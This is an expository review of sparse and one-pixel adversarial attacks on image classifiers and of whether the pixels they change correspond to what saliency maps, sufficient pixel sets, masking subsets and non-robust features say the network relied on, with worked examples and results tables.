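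*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* credits pixel adversarial maps to a study that used a plain convolutional network and 800 CIFAR-10 pictures, and lists a success rate of "79.3% (high-saliency)". This could mean that attacks on salient pixels fooled the network on 79.3% of the pictures, or that 79.3% of the successful attacks hit salient pixels. The second meaning seems somewhat more likely, since VrdAttack fooled even its most vulnerable network on only 60.2% of pictures. With that meaning, the enrichment ratio would be about 1.6 if the salient area were half of the picture and 7.9 if it were a tenth.

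The one-pixel attack uses only the classifier's scores, so a match between its pixels and a gradient-based map can't come from a shared calculation. This strengthens the evidence, but the match could still arise because salient and vulnerable pixels both tend to lie near the centre.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, argue that explanation methods often fail to highlight vulnerable regions. Both claims can be true, because salient pixels may be more likely than others to be vulnerable even though many vulnerable pixels are not salient.

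### How the type of map affects the match

Grad-CAM is too coarse to show whether individual attacked pixels coincide with salient ones. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet18, the last convolutional layer has a 4 by 4 grid, so each cell covers 64 pixels of the image. The 37 vulnerable pixels that VrdAttack found in an average vulnerable image could all fit into one cell.

Gradient saliency does score single pixels, but it measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose that the margin depends on two grey pixels, a and b, in this way:

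margin = 1 + a − 5 × max(0, b − 0.5)

At a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the margin is 1.4. Its derivative is 1 for a and 0 for b, so gradient saliency ranks a first and scores b at zero. But turning a black lowers the margin only to 1, while turning b white lowers it to −1.1 and flips the label. A one-pixel attack must therefore change b. The saliency map and the attack single out different pixels here, although both are correct.

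### Maps that barely depend on the network

Some attribution maps depend more on the image than on what the network has learned. Researchers check for this by randomizing the network's weights, often layer by layer, and recomputing the map. If the map explains the network, it should change substantially. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this model-randomization check and a related one in which researchers train the network on shuffled labels. It treats passing both as necessary but not sufficient, because a map can pass and still be uninformative.

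Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are the best-known failures. Both are variants of gradient saliency that keep only positive signals as they trace the score back through the network.

*FedXCrop* (2026) reports a more recent partial failure, from tests of a crop disease classifier on 40 pictures from its apple classes. The paper compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient saliency over several noisy copies of a picture. The table shows the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization. A value near zero means that the map depends on the learned weights.

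| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Final classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The same and the next group of blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Randomizing the part of the network that assigns the labels hardly changed SmoothGrad's map, and *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the map. SmoothGrad still pointed to diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did, so a map can highlight the right part of an image without showing that the classifier used it.

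The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity, and a high score alone is weak evidence that a map ignores the network's weights. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomization, but only 10.9% of its top tenth of patches stayed the same, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the picture's structure survives in a randomized network.

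With sparse attacks, the attacked pixels and the map may also agree because of the image's own edges and texture. Croce and Hein's texture-bound attack can change only pixels in textured areas or along some edges, so a map that follows edges and texture would match it well even if the network had little influence on the map or on which pixels were attacked.

Researchers could test for this by recomputing the map after randomizing the network's weights and counting how many attacked pixels it still covers. If the trained network's map covers 60% of them and the randomized network's map covers 50%, only the 10-point difference is evidence of what the network learned.

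### How the map changes after an attack

Vargas and Su suggested that adversarial images work by disturbing the saliency map enough to change the label. They called this conflicting saliency and compared it to taking away the network's attention, where "attention" means only the area that a map highlights.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, attacked a ResNet for CIFAR-10 with a pixel attack, which changes a few pixels strongly, and PGD, which changes every pixel slightly. For each attack, they drew gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps of the original and altered images for the predicted, true and wrong labels.

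| Map | After a pixel attack | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, predicted label | Shifts to the changed pixels | Spreads out around the original region |
| Grad-CAM, predicted label | Shifts towards the changed pixels or away from them | Stays on the original region |
| Grad-CAM, true label | Changes little | Becomes strongly distorted |
| Grad-CAM, wrong label | Changes the most | Moves close to the original map for the true label |

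A successful attack changes the predicted label, so the first two rows compare maps for different labels, such as the "ship" map of the original image and the "cat" map of the altered one. Maps for two labels might differ even on the same unaltered image. The last two rows avoid this problem by keeping the label fixed. In those rows, the pixel attack seems to have mostly added evidence for "cat" and left the evidence for "ship" in place, while PGD seems to have turned the ship's own region into evidence for the wrong label.

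Kotyan and Vargas take these results as support for conflicting saliency, but they judged only a few examples by eye. They also count shifts both towards and away from the changed pixels as support, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A useful control would be a pixel change that fails to flip the label. If the map shifts just as much, the shift can't explain the misclassification.

Another problem is that their saliency maps used guided backpropagation, which fails the randomization check. An extreme colour creates a sharp spot, and a map that follows image structure might highlight that spot whatever the network had learned. This can't be the whole explanation, since the map for the true label changed little on the same altered picture. The Grad-CAM results avoid this weakness but are much coarser.

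Even a reliable map computed after the attack explains the prediction for the altered picture, not the original. In the example with the two grey pixels, b has a derivative of 0 in the original picture. Once the attack has turned b white, its derivative is −5, and gradient saliency ranks it far above a. The new map correctly shows that the altered picture's label is sensitive to b. But in the original picture, b could have taken any value from 0 to 0.5 without affecting the margin, so using the new map to explain the original prediction would wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on b.

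Maps of altered pictures are more useful for testing attribution methods. If an attack has changed a single pixel, restoring that pixel's colour brings back the original label, so the wrong prediction must depend on it. A map of that prediction should highlight the pixel, or at least the area around it. The map may therefore be at fault in the cases where Grad-CAM's highlighting moved away from the changed pixels.

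### Whether the gradient predicts the effect of a pixel

Gradient saliency can show which pixels are useful to an attack only if pixels with large derivatives also have large effects when their colours change completely. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how far this is true. Like Sparse-RS, its attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), swaps pixels and keeps only the swaps that lower the loss, but it uses the gradient to help choose which pixels to try.

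To rank the pixels it has not yet changed, GRS calculates how much each could lower the margin if the gradient stayed constant:

Φᵢ = Σ_c max(−g_ic(1 − x_ic), g_ic x_ic)

Here g_ic is the derivative of the margin with respect to channel c of pixel i, and x_ic is that channel's original value, between 0 and 1. If the derivative is negative, raising the value lowers the margin, and the value can rise by at most 1 − x_ic. If the derivative is positive, reducing the value lowers the margin, and the value can fall by at most x_ic.

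This score differs from gradient saliency because it accounts for how far a value can move. A channel at 0.95 with a derivative of −3 contributes only 0.15 because it can rise by just 0.05, while a channel at 0.1 with a derivative of −1 contributes 0.9. Gradient saliency would rank the first channel higher because its derivative is larger in magnitude.

The gradient does not stay constant, however, and the paper derives a limit on the resulting error. If Δm is the true change in the margin when pixel i changes by v, then:

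|Δm − ⟨gᵢ, v⟩| ≤ λᵢC / 2

The term ⟨gᵢ, v⟩ is the predicted change, C is the number of channels, and λᵢ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. For the proof, consider the colour a fraction t of the way from its old value to its new one, where the gradient has changed by at most λᵢt‖v‖. Integrating along the path shows that the prediction error is at most λᵢ‖v‖²/2, and ‖v‖² is at most C because no channel can change by more than 1.

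For example, suppose the gradient predicts a drop of 0.6 in the margin and λᵢ is 0.5. In a colour image the error can be as large as 0.75, so the actual change in the margin could be anything from a drop of 1.35 to a rise of 0.15. If no channel could move by more than 8/255, as in many attacks that change every pixel, the predicted drop would be at most about 32 times smaller, but the limit on the error would be about 1,000 times smaller. A gradient can therefore predict the effect of small changes well but still be unreliable for sparse attacks.

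The researchers stopped searches before steps 100 and 1,000 on images where the attack had not yet succeeded. At each stopping point, they tried every possible single addition to the support and every possible single removal, then compared the results with the predictions. The table gives the correlations before step 1,000. The researchers did not estimate λᵢ, and common networks meet the bound's smoothness condition only piecewise.

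| Networks | Predicted and true margin change, new pixels | Predicted and true ranking, new pixels | Predicted and true ranking, pixels already changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
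| Four robust ImageNet networks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Standard ImageNet network | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |

The gradient is at best a weak predictor of which new pixels will be effective. On the two networks trained against sparse attacks, pixels with higher gradient rankings tend to be less effective.

The top of the ranking can mislead even when the ranking as a whole is slightly informative. On two robust ImageNet networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, the top 0.1% of pixels had predicted margin changes of −0.074 and −0.079 on average. The true averages were +0.020 and +0.053, so changing one of these pixels usually made the attack harder. An ordinary pixel from the bottom of the ranking raised the margin less, by 0.003 and 0.006. According to the paper, the network's response is least linear at the pixels with the largest gradients.

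The top pixels did lower the margin on the two robust CIFAR-10 networks for which the paper reports this breakdown, by 0.072 and 0.110. The predicted drops were five to six times as large, at 0.461 and 0.564. The top 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image is only about one pixel.

Following the ranking too closely made the attack weaker. GRS draws new pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the standardized score and a lower T favours the top of the ranking. On the two ImageNet networks the researchers used to choose their settings, 7.4% and 7.8% of pictures were still classified correctly after the attack at T = 4, compared with 13.0% and 11.0% at T = 1.

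The gradient does much better at estimating what an already changed pixel contributes. GRS multiplies the pixel's derivative by the change in its colour, which resembles the attribution method that multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. The correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 on robust ImageNet networks are high enough to help decide which pixels to remove. The error bound doesn't explain the difference, because removing a change moves the colour just as far as making it. One possible reason is that the search has already kept some pixels with large real effects, which are easier to tell apart from the rest.

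All of these measurements come from pictures the search had already altered. By step 1,000 the search has changed as many pixels as it is allowed, often to extreme colours, and the only pictures left are those it has not yet caused the network to misclassify. The gradient may be a better guide at the start. On three robust ImageNet networks, the search accepted gradient-guided swaps 1.2 to 2.2 times as often as the random swaps of Sparse-RS before step 100, but only 0.5 to 0.8 times as often before step 1,000.

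Comparing GRS with another attack, GreedyPixel, gives more direct evidence about clean pictures. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels once, by their gradient saliency in the original picture, and sets their colours one at a time in that order. The researchers limited it to the top k pixels, so it changes only those that a saliency map would mark. GRS could change the same number of pixels anywhere in the picture.

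| Networks | Pixels allowed | Still correct after GreedyPixel | Still correct after GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 10 | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 20 | 48.2% to 69.4% | 3.1% to 11.8% |
| Standard ImageNet network | 50 | 42.2% | 3.3% |
| Four robust ImageNet networks | 50 | 19.0% to 58.6% | 4.0% to 26.4% |

On many pictures, a small set of pixels could flip the label, but GreedyPixel failed when restricted to the most salient pixels. Some of these failures may occur because it doesn't revise the pixels' colours as a group. Running GRS's colour search on the same pixels would show how many of the failures are due to their positions.

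### Attacks that start from an attribution map

Agreement between attacked pixels and a saliency or attribution map is uninformative if the attack used the map to choose the pixels. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) presents such an attack, although it is not strictly sparse because it limits the total size of the changes rather than their number.

SPARC divides the image into superpixels, then repeatedly hides a random group of them and queries the classifier. A superpixel's importance is the average score of the predicted label over the trials in which that superpixel stayed visible. This adapts RISE, an attribution method based on random masking. In an untargeted attack, SPARC divides the allowed change among the superpixels in proportion to their importance and alters them in batches until the label changes. If that fails, it makes stronger changes to the most important 5% of superpixels.

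The attack fooled an Inception-v3 network on 99.6% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using an average of 72 queries each. Ho and colleagues call its perturbations interpretable because they concentrate on the most important regions. But the attack uses a RISE map to place the perturbations, so they would closely match that map on every picture, even if it misidentified the regions the network relies on. The 72 queries include those used to make the map, so each map comes from at most about 70 masked pictures on average and may be quite noisy.

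RISE also had an ambiguous result in the randomization check. *qZACH-ViT* found that RISE maps still had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals after the model's weights were randomized, although the patch ranking deteriorated and the top patches overlapped less.

The high success rate shows that changes concentrated in the map's high-scoring regions are usually enough to flip the label. Running SPARC with the importance scores shuffled among the superpixels would test whether the map itself matters. If the shuffled version needed many more queries, that would show that the map contains useful information about where the network is sensitive.

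Other attacks share part of their calculation with an attribution method. JSMA ranks colour values by their gradients, and GRS draws new pixels from a gradient ranking, so both will tend to overlap with gradient saliency. CornerSearch uses no gradients, but its first step changes one pixel at a time and records the scores, much like an occlusion map with a one-pixel patch. A match between the pixels CornerSearch selects and a gradient map would therefore be better evidence than a match with an occlusion map.

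## Whether a pixel that can flip a prediction is one the prediction depended on

If changing one pixel flips a label, it is tempting to conclude that the classifier relied on that pixel when it labelled the original picture. The toy example with two grey pixels has already shown why this does not follow. A similar linear classifier, with pixels A and B between 0 (black) and 1 (white), lets us compare each pixel's contribution with the damage that an attack can do there. Its margin is:

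margin = 0.5 + 2A − 3B

In the picture, A is 0.9 and B is 0.05, so the margin is 2.15.

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Contribution to the margin | Largest drop an attack can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | −3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 2.85 |

A one-pixel attack has to change B, whose present value hardly matters, because even turning A black leaves a margin of 0.35.

In a linear classifier, changing a pixel with value x and positive weight w can lower the score by at most wx, which is the pixel's contribution to the score. If the weight is negative, the change can lower the score by at most |w|(1 − x), which depends on how much brighter the pixel could become.

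B's darkness counts as support when we compare it with a bright B, and that comparison is fair if B is often bright in pictures of other classes. But if B lies in a corner that is dark in nearly every picture, its darkness doesn't help tell the classes apart, and only an attacker would make it white.

### What a successful attack proves

An attack does prove something definite about sufficient pixel sets. For a classifier f and a picture x, a set of positions E is sufficient if:

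f(z) = f(x) for every picture z with zᵢ = xᵢ at all i in E

Every successful support shares at least one pixel with every sufficient pixel set. Suppose a successful support S and a sufficient set E had no pixel in common. The attacked picture matches the original everywhere outside S, so it would match on all of E. Since E is sufficient, the label would then be the same as before, but the attack changed it.

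A vulnerable pixel therefore belongs to every sufficient pixel set, as Bassan and Katz (2022) prove in *Towards Formal XAI*, where they connect the result to one-pixel attacks. For ResNet18, VrdAttack found about 37 such pixels in the average vulnerable CIFAR-10 picture, and any sufficient set for that picture must include all of them. By the same reasoning, if a picture has five sufficient sets with no pixels in common, an attack must change at least five pixels, at least one in each set.

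This does not prove that attacked pixels show what the classifier used, as the linear example shows. With B held at 0.05, the margin is at least 0.35 whatever A is, so B alone is a sufficient set. A alone is not, because making B white would flip the label. The only minimal sufficient set therefore leaves out A, even though A contributed 1.8 to the margin.

The definition has this effect because it allows the other pixels to take any colour. A sufficient set must therefore include every pixel where some colour would flip the label, even if that colour never occurs. It may also have to include pixels outside the object. Wang, Chen and colleagues fooled VGG16 on about half of their pictures by changing three background pixels, so in those pictures all the object's pixels together were not a sufficient set.

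### Evidence that the smallest attack misses

The link between attacks and sufficient sets is an instance of a duality logicians have studied since the 1980s. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a general version in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). In their paper, an explanation is a minimal set of pixel values that forces a given label in every picture that contains them, and a counterexample is a minimal set of values that forces a different label. Every explanation must differ from every counterexample in the value of at least one pixel, because otherwise some picture would contain both sets of values and need two labels.

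They illustrated the theorem on small networks that distinguish a handwritten 5 from a 6. Each pixel was black or white, and only those in a chosen patch could vary. For one picture of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and a single black pixel anywhere in it was enough to keep the label. The only counterexample had all 20 pixels white. An attack on this picture must therefore turn every black pixel in the patch white, even though the label did not depend on any particular one.

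In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved a sharper result for a single given picture. A set of positions is a minimal attack if recolouring it can flip the label but recolouring only part of it cannot. A hitting set of a collection shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal attacks, and vice versa.

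A small example shows what this means for reading an attack. Take three pixels, each 0 or 1, and a classifier that answers "yes" when x₁ and (x₂ or x₃) is true. For the picture (1, 1, 1):

| | Sets of pixels |
|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {1, 2} and {1, 3} |
| Minimal attacks | {1} and {2, 3} |

An attack that minimises the number of changed pixels changes only x₁. But the classifier also uses x₂ and x₃, since it would output "no" if both were 0. The attack misses them because each is a backup for the other, and an occlusion map that covers one pixel at a time would miss them for the same reason. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy, such as two headlights or a whole coat of fur, so the smallest attack will tend to change pixels that have no backup.

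A researcher could look for the missing evidence by forbidding the pixels in the first support and running the attack again. In the example, this finds {2, 3}. It would miss any other minimal attack that shares a pixel with the first.

Every pixel in a minimal attack belongs to some minimal sufficient set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. Suppose S is a minimal attack and i is one of its pixels. Changing only the other pixels in S cannot flip the label, so i and the pixels outside S together form a sufficient set. Removing unneeded pixels from this set leaves a minimal sufficient set. Because changing the pixels in S can flip the label, this minimal set must contain at least one of them, and the only one it could contain is i.

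The guarantee holds only for minimal attacks, and practical attacks often return pixel sets that are not minimal. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls a successful set that may contain unneeded pixels a "weak" contrastive explanation. Sparse-RS starts from randomly chosen pixels and can leave unneeded ones in its final set. Restoring the pixels one at a time and checking whether the label stays flipped removes some of them, but a smaller set might still work with different colours.

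### Computing sufficient sets exactly

Finding the smallest sufficient pixel set is harder than finding the smallest attack. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that the first problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Even checking one proposed set requires showing that no colouring of the other pixels would change the prediction.

Bassan and Katz used small attacks to make the search easier. Their program starts with all the pixels fixed and tries to free them one at a time, starting with those a heuristic explanation method ranks least important. A verifier, which can prove statements about a network, checks whether the label could now change. If it could, the pixel stays fixed. A second process looks for vulnerable pixels and for pairs that flip the label together. Every sufficient set contains all the vulnerable pixels and at least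 one pixel from each pair, which gives a lower limit on the set's size.

The tests used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and networks with two hidden layers of 30 and 10 units. After an hour per picture, the size of the set found averaged 1.61 times the lower limit for digits and 1.19 times for clothing. These networks are tiny compared with a ResNet, and the pictures were the 100 in each dataset on which the network was least certain.

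Some recent methods make the task easier by letting the free pixels change colour only slightly. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) both define sufficiency within a small distance of the original picture. A sparse attack that turns pixels pure red may flip the prediction without changing any pixel in such a set, because its colours lie outside the permitted range. Comparing the attack with these methods would require giving both the same range of colours.

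### Small subsets that keep the prediction

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied how predictions are preserved rather than flipped. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, they looked for the few pixels that a network needs to keep its prediction when all the others are set to a fixed, neutral value.

Their method, backward selection, masks pixels one at a time, replacing each with the average value over the dataset. At each step, it masks the pixel whose masking lowers the network's confidence least, until all are masked. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold. Masking one pixel at a time would take about 4 billion runs of the network for a 299 by 299 ImageNet picture, so for ImageNet they used the gradient to choose 100 pixels to mask at each step.

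On CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the subsets that preserved this confidence contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels on average, or 22 to 26 pixels. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 90%, an Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the picture on average.

Carter and colleagues also measured accuracy when they kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture and 10% in each ImageNet picture. The last column gives the accuracy of new networks that they trained and tested only on the selected pixels.

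| Network | Whole pictures | Selected pixels | Random pixels | New network, selected pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% | 65.7% |

Carter and colleagues found that networks treat pixels that make no sense to a person as strong evidence for a class, which they call overinterpretation. Four people who tried to classify CIFAR-10 pictures from 5% of the pixels were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

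The results for new networks partly support the claim that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals in the dataset, because new CIFAR-10 networks trained on random 5% subsets reached only 50% to 54% accuracy, far below those trained on selected pixels. But the selection may also pass on the first network's predictions. A ResNet20 gets 92.5% on whole images, but one trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 got 94.9%. A ResNet18 gets 95.2% on whole images, but one trained on a ResNet20's selection got 92.5%. In both cases, the accuracy is close to that of the network that selected the pixels. Backward selection keeps the pixels that preserve that network's predicted label, so their positions could reveal the label.

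The subsets also depend on the particular trained network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. The first network's subsets therefore do not identify evidence that every good classifier would need.

### Where these subsets lie

On ImageNet, many of the selected pixels were outside the object. For a pizza they followed the plate and table, for a giant panda some were on the bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 pictures, the pixels were concentrated along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds.

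On CIFAR-10, the ResNet20 subsets gathered along the bottom border, but when the researchers broke ties at random instead of in a fixed order, the pixels moved towards the centre. The gradient-based version of the method also selected more pixels near the edges than the original did. The researchers used only the gradient-based version on ImageNet, so some of the concentration at the borders there may come from the algorithm.

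Carter and colleagues reply that every subset is sufficient under masking, whichever method found it. They are right, but this shows only that the border pixels are enough. Other pixels may be enough too, and the network may use both when given the whole picture. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches each picture for several minimal sets of regions that keep 90% of the original score when everything else is blurred, and reports that one picture often has more than one such set.

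More recently, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) confirmed in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that minimal sets vary between network designs, with significantly different sizes and different locations. They also found larger sets for misclassified pictures, whereas Carter and colleagues had found smaller ones, so the size of a set is not yet a reliable sign that a prediction is wrong.

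### Why masking is a weaker test

A subset that passes Carter and colleagues' test keeps the prediction when the other pixels are set to one particular mask value, while a sufficient pixel set keeps it for every value the other pixels are allowed to take. If the mask is one of those allowed values, a sufficient pixel set also keeps the label under masking, but a subset that passes Carter and colleagues' test may not be a sufficient pixel set.

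If masking a pixel in the linear example means setting it to black, keeping A and masking B gives a margin of 2.3, slightly higher than the original 2.15, so A passes the masked test. A fails the stronger test because setting B to white would flip the label. Backward selection would mask B first because this raises the margin, while a one-pixel attack would target B.

Something similar may explain two of Carter and colleagues' findings. The CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more confident on the 5% subsets than on whole pictures, as expected if masking removed evidence against the label. On ImageNet, the most salient pixels were often among the first to be masked. The gradient-based method starts by masking the pixels whose removal should raise confidence most, and those pixels have large derivatives.

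An attack can therefore succeed without changing any pixel in a subset that passes the masked test. The set sizes also suggest this. The average masked subset for ResNet18 has about 26 pixels, while any sufficient pixel set for the average picture that VrdAttack could fool has at least 37. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different trained networks and Carter and colleagues included only confident predictions.

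*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adds a second requirement to the masked test. The selected pixels must produce the original label by themselves, and masking them must change it. In one picture, a set of pixels is enough for the network to predict "ladybug", and without it the network predicts "leaf beetle". Meeting both requirements is better evidence of reliance than meeting either alone, because it rules out a set that produces the label when the remaining pixels would produce it too.

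### Replacing attacked pixels with plausible colours

The most serious objection to inferring reliance from attacks, already raised about background pixels, is that the network may be reacting to an unnatural colour. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that an attack and an explanation can both come from the same optimisation problem, which is to find a picture close to the original that gets the desired label. The problem does not require the new picture to be plausible. Masking faces the same objection, since a picture that is 95% uniform grey is not natural either.

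This suggests testing reliance by replacing the attacked pixels with colours that could plausibly occur there and measuring how much the margin falls. Suppose pixel A varies evenly between 0 and 1 in ordinary pictures, and pixel B between 0 and 0.2. Replacing A at random lowers the margin by 0.8 on average, and replacing B lowers it by 0.15. Even the worst plausible value of B lowers it by only 0.45, so the test ranks A above B, although the attack chose B.

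A defence experiment in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) comes close to this test. It used inpainting, which fills damaged parts of a picture from their surroundings. The program flags pixels with an extreme value in at least one colour channel, excludes those in large connected regions or naturally bright areas, and fills in the remaining flagged pixels.

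They applied inpainting to 1,000 successful attacks of each of two kinds on CIFAR-10. It restored the correct label for 87.3% of the pixel-counting Carlini–Wagner attacks and 96.1% of the JSMA attacks. These are the best results from nine settings, and the worst were 76.0% and 63.2%. On unattacked pictures, inpainting reduced the accuracy of the network used for JSMA from 100% to 95.6%. At the best setting, that network classified inpainted pictures correctly about as often whether or not they had been attacked.

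For most of these pictures, the network did not need the exact original colours of the attacked pixels, and a guess based on their neighbours was enough. The extreme values caused the damage. This supports the view that such pixels are weak points, but the experiment is a limited test of reliance. The program uses colour to guess which pixels were attacked, so it may miss some of them and alter others. The experiment also lacks a control, which matters because a network could probably do without the exact colours of a few pixels anywhere, including on a dog's face, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

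A direct test would start from the unattacked picture and the known support S:

plausible drop = m(x) − average of m(x with S replaced)

Here m is the margin, and the average is over many plausible fillings of S. The researcher would compare the drop with those from replacing random sets of pixels, matched for size and distance from the centre, and pixels that an attribution map ranks highly. If replacing the attacked pixels lowers the margin no more than replacing random ones, the attack has found places where strange colours disrupt the prediction. If it lowers the margin much more, the network was using the original content of those pixels.

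Since single pixels are so easy to reconstruct, the test should also replace larger patches around them. Even then, it can miss a dependence if the filling resembles what it replaces. For example, if a network uses the sea to recognise ships, inpainting a patch of sea produces more sea, so the margin would hardly change. Detecting this dependence would require the background swaps of Fatima and colleagues.

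## Whether attacked pixels carry non-robust features

Replacing attacked pixels with plausible colours tests what a network used in one picture. But a network may also learn non-robust features from thousands of training pictures. These are patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks often work by reversing these patterns. If sparse attacks do this too, an attacked pixel could be both a weak point and real evidence for the label. However, their experiments used dense attacks, which change nearly every pixel slightly, so the claim needs separate support for sparse attacks.

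### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as its average brightness or how furry it looks. They rescale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

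Here E is the average over ordinary pictures. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

E[min_{δ∈Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls the left-hand side the feature's robust usefulness. A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary pictures but has a robust usefulness below zero.

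Because Δ is part of the definition, a feature can be robust against one attack and non-robust against another. For example, in a 32 by 32 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, one attacker might be allowed to set ten pixels to any value in that range, and another to change every pixel by up to 8/255.

| Feature | Largest shift, ten pixels changed fully | Largest shift, every pixel changed by 8/255 |
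|---|---|---|
| Average of all 1,024 pixels | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Value of one pixel | 1 | 0.031 |

Whether the feature stays useful under attack also depends on how much it normally varies. Suppose average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1, the single pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and both features have a usefulness of 0.2. Average brightness is then non-robust only against the dense attack, which can lower its usefulness by 0.31, while the sparse attack can lower it by at most 0.1. The single pixel is non-robust only against the sparse attack, which can turn it black or white and push its robust usefulness down to −2, while the dense attack lowers its usefulness by only 0.13.

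The definition also covers features that few people would call evidence for a label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers it vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on ordinary data. For example, suppose a feature measures fur, and we subtract ten times the value of a corner pixel that is black in every ordinary picture. The new feature is exactly as useful as the old one, but an attacker can ruin it by turning the corner white. The corner pixel carries no information about the label, yet a one-pixel attack on it would count as an attack on a useful, non-robust feature.

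Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows combinations of this kind, but reply that their experiments rule out such combinations as the explanation of their results. Experiments therefore matter more than the definition for sparse attacks too.

### Training a network on mislabelled attacks

In their main experiment, they chose a wrong label for each training picture and altered the picture slightly until a standard network predicted that label. They then stored the picture under the wrong label, so a picture of a cat with almost invisible changes might become a training example of "deer". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

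| Training data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, wrong label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Every label in the second and third training sets looks wrong to a person. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something useful from the changes.

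The results with fixed labels are stronger evidence because if every cat is labeled "deer", a network that learns what cats look like will call the test cats "deer" and score close to zero. With random labels, the cat's appearance is merely uninformative, and the attack may add a faint trace of an ordinary, robust deer feature that the new network can learn.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on robust features only. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy with random labels and 6.81% with fixed labels. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the result for the reduced ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. With either total, robust features explain part of the result with random labels, and Goh found no sign that they explain the result with fixed ones.

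*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) frames the question as one of sensitivity versus reliance. A network might be sensitive to a pattern that is useless on ordinary pictures. If attacks exploited such a pattern, a new network trained on the attacked pictures would learn nothing of value. The new networks did learn something of value, so the attacks must have changed patterns that help with ordinary pictures.

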